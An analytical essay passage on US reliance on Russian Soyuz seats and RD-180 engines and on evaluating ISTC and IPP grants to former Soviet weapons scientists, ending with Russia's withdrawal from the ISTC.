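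In April 2008 NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told Congress that a Soyuz took 36 months to build, so NASA had to order that year for flights in 2012. Russia went to war with Georgia in August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008), Bush withdrew a civilian nuclear agreement with Russia from Congress on September 8. On September 30 he signed a law extending NASA's waiver to July 2016. Washington punished Russia by withholding an agreement it could do without, while it kept buying the seats it needed. In January 2013 Congress extended the waiver again, to the end of 2020.

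### The price of a seat

NASA's first deal, in January 2006, cost $43.6 million. According to *NASA Had No Choice But To Buy Soyuz Flights* (2006), this covered one astronaut's flight up, another's flight home, a rescue craft and training. Later prices appear in two audits by NASA's inspector general, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program* (2016) and *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019). Later prices for single contracts appear in The Christian Science Monitor's *$70 million per seat* (2013) and *NASA to spend more than $90 million on additional Soyuz seat* (2020).

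| Purchase | Price per round trip |
|---|---|
| January 2006, with rescue craft and training | $43.6 million |
| April 2013, six seats | $70.6 million |
| Contract extension through 2018, six seats | $82 million |
| From 2017, five seats resold by Boeing | $74.7 million |
| March 2018, two seats | $86 million |
| May 2020, one seat, plus carriage of Russian cargo | $90.25 million |

The price rose by 107 percent from the first purchase to the last. American consumer prices rose by about 28 percent over the same years, so the real increase was about 61 percent.

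This probably understates the rise. The inspector general puts the cheapest round trip at $21.3 million, and Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion* (2016) gives $21.8 million for 2008. The 2006 price is exactly twice the 2008 one, so NASA may have paid for two seats, one for each astronaut. On the inspector general's figures alone, the price went from $21.3 million to $86 million, an increase of 304 percent. (Business Insider's own figure, a 372 percent rise to $81 million by 2018, is a slip for 272 percent.)

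Monopoly explains the increase better than Russia's own costs do, though those costs may account for part of it. The ruble lost about half its value against the dollar in 2014 and 2015, which should have made a capsule built by Russian workers cheaper for Americans, but NASA's price kept rising.

Boeing obtained the seats it resold as a result of the failure of Sea Launch. Energia settled its debt to Boeing partly with rights to Soyuz seats, and Boeing sold five of them to NASA for $373.5 million, slightly less per seat than NASA had been paying Russia.

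### How long the replacement took

NASA stopped flying shuttles in July 2011. It hoped that American companies would be carrying its astronauts by 2015, but Congress gave the program only 38 percent of the money NASA requested for 2011 to 2013, and NASA moved the target to 2017. Charles Bolden, then NASA's administrator, blamed Congress when he signed a $424 million contract for more Soyuz seats in 2013. He was partly right, but by 2016 the inspector general found that technical problems at Boeing and SpaceX had become the main cause of delay. The 12 seats that NASA used or ordered for the period after 2017 cost about $1 billion.

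Besides the cost, relying on Soyuz put NASA's access to the station at risk. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* warned in 2019 that NASA had no plan for reaching the station if delays to the American craft lasted beyond September 2020. Russia was cutting its Soyuz flights from four a year to two, and a capsule ordered that autumn would not be ready until late 2022. If the American craft were late again, the US side of the station would have one crew member, with time for about five and a half hours of research a week.

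NASA asked American companies whether they could provide a ride in 2020, and none responded. In May 2020, NASA bought one more Soyuz seat, which SpaceNews (2020) called an insurance policy. Less than three weeks later, SpaceX launched two NASA astronauts to the station in its Crew Dragon capsule.

### Why the United States bought the RD-180

The RD-180 was a better engine than American companies could build. A large rocket engine burns a little propellant separately to drive its pumps. Many designs throw the gas from this away, but the RD-180 feeds it into the main combustion chamber, which avoids wasting it and allows a much higher pressure. The gas is hot and full of oxygen, so it tends to burn through metal. Soviet engineers had solved this problem with special alloys and coatings, while American engineers had mostly avoided it.

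An order for roughly 100 RD-180 engines, which Lockheed Martin wanted for its Atlas rockets, saved Energomash from closure in 1996. Buying the engines at about $10 million each was far cheaper than developing an American equivalent.

Washington also approved the order because it would keep Russian rocket engineers in paid work at home. Executives at United Launch Alliance, the Boeing-Lockheed Martin joint venture that took over the Atlas in 2006, later stressed this motive when critics attacked the engine. They had an interest in sharing the blame with the government, but the motive was real and consistent with U.S. policy on the space station and launch quotas.

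The Defense Department saw the risk in relying on a Russian engine to launch military satellites, so it allowed the purchase on the condition that an American company would learn to make the engine within a few years. Pratt & Whitney, Energomash's American partner, obtained a license and drawings and made some trial parts. But building a production line would have cost several hundred million dollars or more, and the Russian engines were cheap and arrived on time. The department postponed its deadline and eventually accepted a stockpile of Russian engines instead.

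The INA did little to discourage this trade, because Section 6 applied only to human spaceflight. Smith and Squassoni point out that the original law barred NASA from buying an Atlas V launch for station cargo if any of the money would go to Russia for the engine. But the Air Force could launch a spy satellite on the same rocket without any certification about Russian sales to Iran.

### The threats of 2014

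After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. When the United States restricted high-technology exports, Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, suggested that Americans could reach the station by trampoline. In May he announced that Russia would sell engines only for nonmilitary launches and would not keep the station going past 2020.

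United Launch Alliance had about 16 RD-180s in stock, enough for roughly two years. The Air Force could also use the Delta IV, which had American engines but cost more. Rogozin did not carry out his threat, and deliveries continued that summer. Energomash depended on its American customer for much of its income, so an embargo would have hurt the factory immediately and the Air Force only later.

American attempts to stop the trade were no more successful. On April 30 a federal judge barred United Launch Alliance from paying Energomash, because SpaceX had argued that the money might benefit Rogozin, who was under US sanctions. The judge lifted the order eight days later, after three government departments said they knew of no violation.

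Congress then tried to phase the engine out. In December 2014 it barred new military launch contracts that used Russian engines, with exceptions for engines already on order. Senator John McCain thought the payments subsidized President Vladimir Putin's associates and wanted a strict cap. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, where United Launch Alliance built its rockets, wanted more time. Congress allowed nine engines in November 2015, effectively removed the limit a month later, and in 2016 settled on 18 through the end of 2022.

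United Launch Alliance needed the extra time to design a new rocket, Vulcan. In 2018 it chose the BE-4 engine, made by the American company Blue Origin. Vulcan first flew in January 2024, nearly ten years after Rogozin's threat, and the Space Force approved it for military satellites in March 2025. If Russia had stopped deliveries in 2014, the stockpile would have run out about eight years too early.

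### The engine halt of 2022

On March 3, 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rogozin announced that Russia would send no more rocket engines to the United States and would stop servicing those already there. By then he was head of Roscosmos, the renamed Russian Space Agency. United Launch Alliance already had every engine it needed for its remaining Atlas flights, because it had stopped selling the rocket the year before.

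The halt hurt Northrop Grumman much more than the company that had stored its engines, because Northrop Grumman bought engines as it needed them. It flew cargo to the station on its Antares rocket, whose first stage came from Yuzhmash in Ukraine and used a related engine, the RD-181, from Energomash. The company had parts for only two more launches. After those, it had to launch its cargo ships on SpaceX rockets while it developed a new first stage with an American partner.

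### Running the station together after 2022

The station's two halves still depended on each other. American solar arrays supply much of the Russian segment's electricity, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit. Rogozin alluded to this in February 2022 when he asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe. His successor, Yuri Borisov, said in July that Russia would leave "after 2024". Russia agreed the following spring to stay until 2028, according to Digital Trends' *NASA confirms ISS will host cosmonauts through 2028*.

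Crew exchanges have replaced seat purchases. Rubio's *The Space Contract* describes an indirect first exchange, in which the American company Axiom gave NASA a Soyuz seat it had bought for a 2021 flight in return for a seat on an American craft in 2023. In 2022 NASA and Roscosmos began trading seats directly, without payment. Each country needs at least one person aboard to run its half of the station, and trading seats keeps both halves staffed if one type of capsule has to stop flying. Roscosmos gave a similar reason in The Moscow Times' *Russia, NASA Agree to Continue Joint ISS Flights Until 2025* (2023), saying the flights kept the station reliable.

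In July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, met NASA's administrator in Kazakhstan and committed Russia to the station through 2030, as the other partners had done years earlier. *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026) reports that NASA confirmed his account. The two countries also have a joint plan to wind down flights in late 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026).

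For a while, it was less clear how long the exchange agreement would last. In August, NASA's station manager spoke of extending it by only 12 to 18 months (Revtov 2026, in the newspaper *Izvestia*). By mid-November, Galkin was reporting in the magazine *Profile* that NASA had confirmed an extension to 2030.

The station's retirement may also be delayed. Bakanov said in late October that the partners might not sink it until 2031 or 2032. A NASA spokesman has since said that no technical problem prevents operation after 2030, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. Event Frontier reports that the NASA Authorization Act of 2026 includes language keeping the space station until 2032.

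NASA has reduced its dependence on Russian engines. American cargo ships can now raise the station's orbit, and in 2024 NASA hired SpaceX to build the craft that will steer the station into the ocean, which NASA had once planned to do with Russian Progress ships. NASA still depends on Russia to maintain the Russian modules. A tunnel in one of them has leaked air for years, and in June 2026 five of the seven crew members took shelter in a Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for repairs. NASA and Roscosmos still disagree about how dangerous the leak is.

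### Whether dependence kept the peace or disarmed sanctions

The space station partnership has outlasted almost every other form of cooperation between the American and Russian governments. The best explanation is mutual need, since neither side could have run the station alone at short notice. Crews kept flying even though most of the goodwill had gone, Russian officials threatened to leave in 2014 and 2022, and American officials imposed sanctions after both of Russia's invasions of Ukraine.

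That argument is about preserving the project, but the United States had also wanted the project to influence what Russia sold abroad. Dependence damaged that second aim. Congress waived the Section 6 condition for station purchases while American intelligence was still reporting missile sales, and renewed the waiver weeks after the war in Georgia. In 2014 the government exempted the station and the engines from its sanctions, and these were the parts of the space relationship that earned Russia the most American money.

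It is less certain that firmer sanctions would have achieved much. The condition had been in force for five years without clearly stopping the missile trade, and NASA's payments were small beside Russia's oil and gas income. By granting the waivers, Washington gave up a weak source of leverage. It also showed Moscow that it would give way on a condition once keeping it became burdensome, which may have mattered more.

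The damage came mainly from one-sided dependence. From 2011 to 2020 NASA could not fly anyone without Russia, while Russia could, with difficulty, have flown its own crews without NASA's money. The price of a seat rose throughout that period. Since Crew Dragon began flying, NASA has paid nothing for the Soyuz seats it gets in exchange for Crew Dragon seats.

### Warning signs and precautions

Time is the most useful measure of dependence. A buyer is exposed if its stock will run out before it can build or buy a replacement. In 2014 the Air Force had a two-year supply of RD-180 engines and needed ten years to replace them. NASA had to order a Soyuz three years ahead, but it repeatedly learned of delays to American spacecraft with less notice than that.

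The early signs appeared in budgets and laws before anyone in Moscow made a threat. Bush cancelled the lifeboat to save money. The Defense Department let its deadline for producing the engine in America slip. Congress set expiry dates for the waivers but did not provide enough money to have a replacement ready by then. Congress would have done better to budget for the replacement as part of the partnership, and to pay for it while the Russian seats were still free.

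The United States had held the right to produce the RD-180 for years, but in 2014 the license was a poor substitute for a working factory because nobody had trained the workers or proved that American-made parts would survive the engine's hot oxygen. A small production run, even at a high price, would have shortened the wait for American-made engines.

A second supplier costs more than it first appears. By 2019 NASA had awarded $8.5 billion to develop and fly commercial crew craft. The contracts included seats for at least 48 astronauts. The same number of Soyuz seats would have cost about $3.8 billion at recent prices, so independence cost roughly $4.7 billion more. NASA also agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices, partly to keep it as a second provider, and the inspector general judged $187 million of that unnecessary.

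Paying two companies was still the right decision. Boeing got the larger contract and had the longer history in human spaceflight, but if NASA had chosen only Boeing, the agency would probably have kept buying Soyuz seats for years after 2020. NASA now depends in the same way on an American company, SpaceX. isstracker.pl's *NASA to add missions to SpaceX commercial crew contract* reports that in May 2026 the agency announced plans for six more SpaceX missions without competition, in case Boeing's capsule never qualifies.

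A buyer should attach conditions on its partner's conduct to purchases it can stop without much harm to itself. In 2005, NASA could have stopped paying for Russian research or spare hardware, but it could not stop paying for the Soyuz lifeboat. If a program has to get something essential from its partner, trading like for like, such as one seat for another, is safer than paying cash, because each side loses the same thing if the other withdraws.

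## Judging whether the expertise stayed put

NASA could judge its purchases by whether crews reached the space station. Governments that paid weapons scientists to keep their knowledge at home had no such test. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by the end of 2007 the ISTC had funded 2,578 proposals for $785 million and counted 69,218 participants, more than Schweitzer's estimate of 60,000 specialists with hands-on experience of weapons. We can't tell from this count of people who received money whether any of them turned down a foreign buyer because of it.

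### Why success is hard to see

People who sell weapons knowledge hide the sales, sometimes for many years. Sixteen years passed between Danilenko's approach to the Iranian embassy and the UN inspectors' report on a foreign expert's help. Even ordinary emigration is hard to track. A Pentagon adviser quoted in Issues in Science and Technology said that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had left the former Soviet Union, but no one knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons.

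Dangerous sales are also rare. The ISTC was supporting about 12,500 scientists and engineers in March 1996. Suppose that five of them, or one in 2,500 (an invented rate), would have sold something dangerous without the money. Stopping four of them would be a great success, but an evaluator would have to detect the difference between five secret sales and one. Even one sale could matter, and the National Academies warned of this in 1996 by citing Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

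What would have happened without the program is just as hard to establish. Few specialists wanted to emigrate, and the Russian government controlled the movements of many who knew secrets. The Russian economy also grew by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006, so scientists would have become less desperate even if the West had paid them nothing.

Officials therefore relied on what they could count. The Energy Department aimed for IPP to support 17,000 weapons scientists a year by 2015 and to create private jobs for 11,000 by 2019. GAO found that to set these targets, the department had started from an old estimate of 60,000 specialists at risk, subtracted those other programs supported, and made assumptions about how many would leave the work force. In 2006 the department acknowledged that the number at risk had dropped to about 35,000, but it kept the targets.

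### What visitors and outside experts concluded

The National Research Council published an early outside assessment, *The ISTC After Two Years*, in 1996. Its committee visited 13 institutes with ISTC projects and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that the center had met its primary objective of offering weapons scientists other work. The committee could not say whether their knowledge had spread, only that no data had emerged showing that anyone with crucial expertise had fled to a rogue state. It thought the ISTC deserved part of the credit for this.

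The evidence doesn't really support giving the ISTC that credit. The scientists the committee describes were living partly on ISTC grants, and the committee had no similar group without grants to compare them with. It also said that people had stayed because the government controlled anyone with a security clearance and because the scientists themselves wanted to work in Russia, though it admitted that both factors were very difficult to measure.

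The problem is worst at Arzamas-16, one of the two laboratories that received the most grants. The committee itself thought foreign recruiters were less likely to lure scientists from there than from elsewhere, because the city was remote and the government tightly restricted movement. If nobody left, the restrictions may have done more than the grants to keep them there. At the bioweapons institute in Obolensk, where control was looser, staff said that many of the best scientists had left, but did not know or would not say where they had gone.

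The committee's visits also suggested a better test, which it did not carry out. ISTC money made up 10 to 50 percent of the budget at some institutes but less than 2 percent at the Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research center in Moscow. If the grants worked, then among institutes that the government guarded equally closely, foreign recruiters should have had less success at those that relied more on ISTC money.

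Four years later NASA paid for a review of what its partnership with Russia had achieved beyond the space station. Logsdon and Millar invited ten specialists in Russian affairs and security policy to write short papers and discuss them for a day in December 2000. Logsdon and Millar had full editorial independence, although NASA reviewed a draft. They promised the participants anonymity, which encouraged frankness but means readers can't tell who held which opinion. At least one participant, Rose Gottemoeller, had worked on the partnership at the White House in 1993, and Leon Fuerth, one of its main architects, addressed the group.

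Nearly all the participants thought the partnership had significantly changed the Russian space industry, but most thought it had less influence outside the space program. One said the US government believed Russian aerospace firms had made far fewer dubious transfers to countries such as Iran than other industries had, especially nuclear power. Another said that most of the Russian Space Agency's exporters now had an export control department or trained staff, and that the agency's commission had recently rejected a contract with Taiwan.

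One dissenter called the station "hardly significant" as a measure against the spread of missiles, because it could involve only a small part of the rocket industry and the basic technology was fifty years old. Another participant thought China's Shenzhou spacecraft was clearly an upgrade of Russia's Soyuz, and worried that many other transfers to China might be happening "without the United States noticing".

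If the partnership had an effect, it would be strongest inside the space sector, so the pattern is evidence that it worked. But, as with the commercial launch contracts, the leading firms would probably have looked better than the rest of Russian industry even without the partnership. Logsdon and Millar concluded that nobody had yet seriously tried to measure the effects directly.

### Asking 602 scientists

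Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed the scientists themselves. The State Department paid for the survey to evaluate the ISTC. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists, mostly at 20 institutes the researchers had picked in advance. Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and failed, and 38 percent had never applied. Ball said she knew of no earlier study that systematically compared participants in American nonproliferation programs with nonparticipants.

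Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, report that one-fifth of the scientists would consider working in a rogue state, meaning Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Ball, gives the exact figure, 21 percent. The share was 12 percent among scientists with Western grants and 25 percent among those without. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 6 points by a simple calculation. The real margin is somewhat wider because colleagues at one institute tend to think alike, but the gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

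Recipients and nonrecipients may have differed in other ways. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go, so a group with more of them would look safer whether or not it had grants. Researchers can adjust for this with regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike in the traits on record. In their 2008 article on other questions from the same survey, Gerber and Ball used regressions that included age, ethnicity, scientific field, type of employer, position, publications, patents and income. Regression can't adjust for traits the interviewers never recorded, such as what a scientist thought of the West before applying.

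Experience of weapons research made no difference to willingness. This is only mildly reassuring, because it means the people with the most dangerous knowledge were as tempted as their colleagues.

The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* found that Russian grants, unlike Western ones, did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in a rogue state. This weakens one rival explanation for the effect of Western grants, that good scientists win grants and also have better options than working in Iran. If that fully explained the effect, winners of Russian grants should have been less willing too. The difference may come from the foreign contacts that accompanied Western grants, or from the amount of money, since Russian grants were relatively small.

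It would have been more informative to compare the scientists who won Western grants with those who applied and failed, since both groups had wanted to work with the West. Ball's 25 percent combines the failed applicants with people who never applied. The survey included only about 70 failed applicants, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Who was missing from the survey

The atomic ministry refused to let the interviewers into its institutes, so the survey left out the nuclear weapons designers who had worried Western governments most. The interviewers worked only at "open" institutes, which had done civilian as well as military research, and only at those where someone had received ISTC money. The leaders of one institute became suspicious and ordered them to leave.

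In 2004 Ball and Gerber got answers from 600 scientists at 11 closed biological institutes. To gain access, they had to hire the institutes' own employees as interviewers, so scientists might have had to tell a colleague whether work in North Korea appealed to them. Gerber and Ball left these answers out of their 2008 analysis, although they found that the scientists' attitudes to other subjects were very similar to those in the first survey.

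The survey of scientists' willingness to leave also missed those who had already left. The interviewers had to replace 230 of the scientists they first selected. Of these, 130 were working abroad or at a distant location, and 83 no longer worked at the institute. Most of them had probably gone to Western countries or to other jobs in Russia.

It is also unclear what a "yes" meant. Someone who would consider a job in Syria might never look for one, or might be thinking of civilian chemistry. The answers may also have understated scientists' willingness to take such jobs, because the interviewers said that the study would evaluate Western aid programs, which gave people with Western grants a reason to sound reassuring. The headline question was about moving abroad, so it did not cover what Parrish and Robinson had called brain drain through training.

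Gerber and Ball's earlier focus groups are a reason for some caution about how grants affect scientists' principles. All the participants were physicists with ISTC funding, yet two of the four groups rejected the idea that scientists are responsible for how others use their work. One of those two groups compared a scientist to a "prostitute" who does whatever clients will pay for.

The survey is still the best evidence that the grants worked, because it compared people who had received them with people who had not. It supports the fairly modest conclusion that scientists with Western grants in mixed civilian and military institutes were less likely to say they would work for a rogue state. Whether the grants caused this difference depends on how the scientists came to receive them.

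### How selection can create or hide an effect

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 scientists, half have friends and colleagues in the West, and 10 percent of these would consider working in a rogue state. The other half are isolated, and 30 percent of them would consider it. Without any program, 50 connected scientists and 150 isolated ones would consider it, or 20 percent of the total. A funder has 500 grants to give.

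In the first case, the grants do not affect anyone's willingness to go. Connected scientists hear about the grants first and know how to write a proposal, so they win 400 grants and isolated scientists win 100. Among the recipients, 40 connected and 30 isolated scientists are willing to go, which is 14 percent. Among the scientists without grants, 10 connected and 120 isolated scientists are willing to go, which is 26 percent.

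In the second case, a grant halves a scientist's willingness, and the funder seeks out the people most at risk. The funder gives 400 grants to isolated scientists, whose rate of willingness falls to 15 percent, and 100 to connected ones, whose rate falls to 5 percent.

| | Useless grants, mostly to connected scientists | Effective grants, mostly to isolated scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients willing to go | 70 of 500 (14%) | 65 of 500 (13%) |
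| Nonrecipients willing to go | 130 of 500 (26%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Apparent effect | 12 points | 1 point |
| People whose minds the grants changed | 0 | 65 |

The first funder could announce a success almost as large as the one in Ball's survey, while the second might well lose its budget. An evaluator who knew which scientists had Western ties could correct both mistakes by comparing grantees only with non-grantees who were similarly connected. In the first case, 10 percent of connected scientists would be willing to go with or without a grant, so the apparent effect would disappear.

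Both kinds of selection affected the ISTC. Applicants did better if they knew a Western collaborator and could write a competitive proposal, which would exaggerate the benefit of a grant. But American reviewers sometimes preferred a weaker proposal from an institute that worried them, which would hide some of the benefit. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 13 points, but smaller seems more likely because most scientists had to apply for the money themselves.

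### Whether IPP paid the right people

A grant that makes its recipient more loyal still does little good if the recipient has no weapons expertise to sell. In its 2007 audit of IPP, GAO checked whether recipients had such expertise. The auditors chose 207 of the program's 929 projects and found usable payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. Of these people, 3,472 (54 percent) had claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. The program's guidance required at least 60 percent of each team to have such experience from before 1991, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short.

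Staff who claimed weapons experience received a larger share of the money than their share of the headcount. They averaged about $5,000 each, compared with about $2,900 for those who claimed none. Staff without claimed weapons experience received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to staff on these projects.

The figures were also unreliable because scientists declared their own weapons experience. Some may have hidden it, since three American laboratory officials told GAO that Russian law forbade asking about it. An earlier audit had found that 90 percent of the people on one project lacked weapons experience. The laboratory in charge insisted that the audit was wrong and that the scientists had been told not to discuss their weapons work. But GAO found from payment records that they had been free to declare it.

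Other cases are harder to excuse. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152, and GAO found no sign that the department had checked the additions. An American laboratory official was confident that another project supported former biological weapons scientists. When the auditors visited, the Russian project leader told them that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons, and the department cancelled the project.

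GAO also found 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said the program helped them recruit and keep young scientists, who might otherwise move to the West. Some American laboratory officials defended this by saying that older scientists pass their expertise on to younger ones. Representative John Dingell instead asked whether the program had "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists*. Dingell had the better argument, because a young physicist who moves to California won't be working at a Russian weapons institute and is unlikely to be recruited by Iran.

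The department's job figures were weaker still. It said IPP had helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs, but 898 were part-time, and nobody had checked the total. One American company had estimated its share of the jobs by dividing its spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by an average engineer's salary. An institute that had reported 350 jobs could confirm no more than 160. Another project's reported total was 510 jobs, but a separate Energy Department contract had paid for more than 400 of them, and at most 12 people were still doing related work.

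### The Energy Department's reply

The department agreed with eight of GAO's eleven recommendations but objected to the main one, which was to reassess whether the program was still necessary. The department said it had already done so in 2004 and 2006. GAO replied that those reviews had covered all the department's work with weapons scientists, including the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had since ended.

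The department also complained that the auditors had chosen their sample by judgment instead of at random. This is a fair criticism of the 54 percent figure, and GAO said its findings did not apply to the whole program. But it is a poor defense of the program, because the department had no reliable figure of its own. Its total of 16,770 scientists included people with no weapons experience.

GAO later reported that, after a congressional hearing, the department reviewed every payment since 1994, found at least one institute of possible concern and cancelled two projects there. The department also decided to phase out more than 50 projects at lower-priority institutes by 2010, and its intelligence office began checking the backgrounds of everyone on a project.

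The department then stopped judging the program by the numbers of scientists and jobs. Its only remaining performance measure was the amount of money from sources other than the US government. Auditors can easily verify that amount, but it has little to do with the spread of weapons knowledge. Relying on it could even steer the program toward prosperous institutes, which can most easily share the cost and pose the least risk.

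### The Bushehr charge

In early 2008 Dingell and another Democratic congressman, Bart Stupak, accused the department of subsidizing two Russian institutes that were helping to build Iran's Bushehr reactor (*DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran*, Physics Today, 2008). They said the institutes had received $3.4 million from IPP.

Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman told a House hearing on February 7 that the program was not helping Iran's nuclear work, because scientists got paid only when they delivered a product. Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that when Dingell asked whether some of the money had gone to the institutes' overhead, Bodman admitted he did not know.

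His defense works for an individual scientist but not for an institute. When a program helps pay an institute's overhead and salaries, the institute has more money for everything else it does. Nobody showed that IPP money had paid for work on Bushehr, and the reactor was a civilian project that the Russian government had openly approved. But an evaluator who looked only at the IPP projects would have recorded them as peaceful work and missed the institutes' Iranian contracts. In a later statement from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Dingell said that in some cases officials had learned of an institute's Iranian work only after the American projects had ended.

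### What a new program should record from the start

Before paying anyone at an institute, funders need to list everyone there who has dangerous knowledge, including those who do not apply. Someone outside the institute should check their experience, and check again whenever the team changes. Funders also need to know about each institute's other foreign contracts. Russian secrecy would have prevented much of this, but the funders had the most power to insist on these steps before the first payment.

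The next step is to arrange a comparison group, which may cost very little because the ISTC already had more good proposals than its funders would pay for. The State Department could have funded the few teams that worried it most and chosen among the rest by lottery. Apart from the grant, the lottery's losers would then have resembled its winners, even in traits that nobody had thought to record. If officials found a lottery unacceptable, they could have compared the proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost.

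Evaluators should then follow everyone in both groups for several years, including people who change jobs or move abroad, and pay them for their time. They could ask about the following:

| What to ask about | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Approaches from foreign clients, and the replies | Approaches are more common than sales, so a change is easier to see |
| Other paid work and its share of the week | Grants usually left scientists with time for other clients |
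| Teaching and remote consulting | Scientists can pass on knowledge without moving |
| Where former colleagues now work | People who have left are the hardest to reach |

Scientists will not always answer truthfully. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Survey Research in Russia*, discusses how to design surveys that get sincere answers to sensitive questions there. One established method is the list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would work in North Korea". Each person says only how many are true for them. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.1, about 20 percent of the second group would have agreed with the sensitive statement, but no interviewer would know which people they were. However, the method needs many more respondents than a direct question.

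Awarding grants by a good lottery could show whether grants changed scientists' income, contacts and willingness to work for dangerous clients, which is more than the ISTC or IPP ever established. It could not show whether a program had prevented sales of expertise, because there would be too few sales in either group.

The program also needs a rule for when to stop. The State Department "graduated" institutes from its ISTC funding once they met standards such as paying salaries regularly and attracting money from elsewhere. The Energy Department had no such rule for IPP, and in 2007 it was still supporting 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department thought no longer needed American help.

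## Preparing for the politics to turn: how joint science with Russia ended

While American auditors were asking when payments to Russian weapons scientists should stop, the Russian government was losing interest in the money. In 2006 its spokesmen began saying that the work of moving these scientists into civilian research was complete. Over the next two decades Russia closed some of the joint programs and Western governments closed others, usually with little preparation for the people and records left behind.

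### The hope of binding Russia to the West

Many supporters of joint science hoped it would keep experts at home and also attach Russia itself to Western institutions, through ties among scientists, engineers and managers. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* describes the center's aim as integrating former defense scientists "into the world scientific community". Supporters expected that Russians who worked with Western partners would come to depend on them for money, reputation and interesting problems. They would also use their influence in Moscow to argue for restraint, because a quarrel with the West would put their own work at an end.

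The idea that scientists had influence in Moscow came from experience. In WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*, Lisa Bergstrom recalls that Soviet physicists helped persuade their government to accept the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group set up earthquake sensors near both countries' test sites to show that a complete ban could be verified. At the time, half the members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had trained and worked as scientists or engineers.

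Some donors hoped for particular favors in return for their aid. According to Schweitzer's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*, Japan expected its aid to influence Russian policy on the islands near Hokkaido that Soviet troops occupied in 1945 and Russia still holds.

Russian legislators who opposed the ISTC in 1993 feared spying, but they also thought the foreigners were solving a problem that did not exist, because Russian weapons scientists were too loyal to sell secrets and "primitive" organizations in the Middle East could not have built the weapons anyway. The officials who supported the center expected Russia's shortage of money to be temporary, and Schweitzer himself predicted that the center would last ten years. It was optimistic to expect a lasting political alliance from something the Russians regarded as a stopgap. In 2000, most of the specialists at NASA's workshop on the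 space station partnership thought the partnership had little influence outside the space program.

### Russia leaves the ISTC

In December 2009 Russia pressed the ISTC's board to declare that the scientific communities of the former Soviet Union had "regained much of their potential". David Hoffman, a journalist who had covered the weapons complex since 1992, suggested in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010) that Moscow may have taken this statement as its cue to leave. On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the center and gave no explanation. The Russian parliament had never ratified the founding agreement, which probably made leaving easier.

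WMD Junction reports that for nine months nobody knew what would happen to 342 projects under way. In June 2011 Russia agreed to let every approved project finish, and the following month it gave formal notice that it would leave in 2015. The center cut its staff, which had once reached 253, to 118. It closed its Moscow office in July 2015 and moved to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*.

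Hoffman had expected the center to close, because Russia was its host. It survived because it also had projects outside Russia. In 2011 its projects in Ukraine, Georgia, Belarus and Central Asia were worth about $95 million, compared with $155 million in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program*.

### Why Russia wanted to leave

Russia no longer needed the money. By 2011 it had almost $500 billion in currency reserves. "The mission has been accomplished," said Sergei Kislyak, Russia's ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the center's founding. He had grounds for saying so, since GAO had found in 2007 that senior officials at many of the institutes thought they could do without Western support.

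Pride did matter, though. Dvorkin (2015), in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, writes that Russians were generally very satisfied with American help, but that some high-ranking officials called the Americans' access to military secrets humiliating. Dvorkin, a retired major general, dismissed this complaint. He noted that officials had said much the same about foreign inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant, although an arms control treaty allowed such inspections on both sides and no American seemed to feel humiliated. But under Nunn–Lugar the Americans paid and only the Russians were inspected, so the comparison rather supports the officials.

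The donors were slow to adjust. By the later 2000s they wanted Russia to pay more for ISTC projects, but they also wanted the center to keep its tax and customs privileges and carry on as before. In a book talk at the Wilson Center, Schweitzer argued that they had failed to see how important it was to change their donor–recipient approach.

The security services had their own objection. Kevin Ryan, a retired American brigadier general at Harvard, said that Russia's Federal Security Service and the FBI both worried that scientists would give away secrets during peaceful projects, but that the Russians considered the risk higher. Russia's security services had become much stronger under Vladimir Putin.

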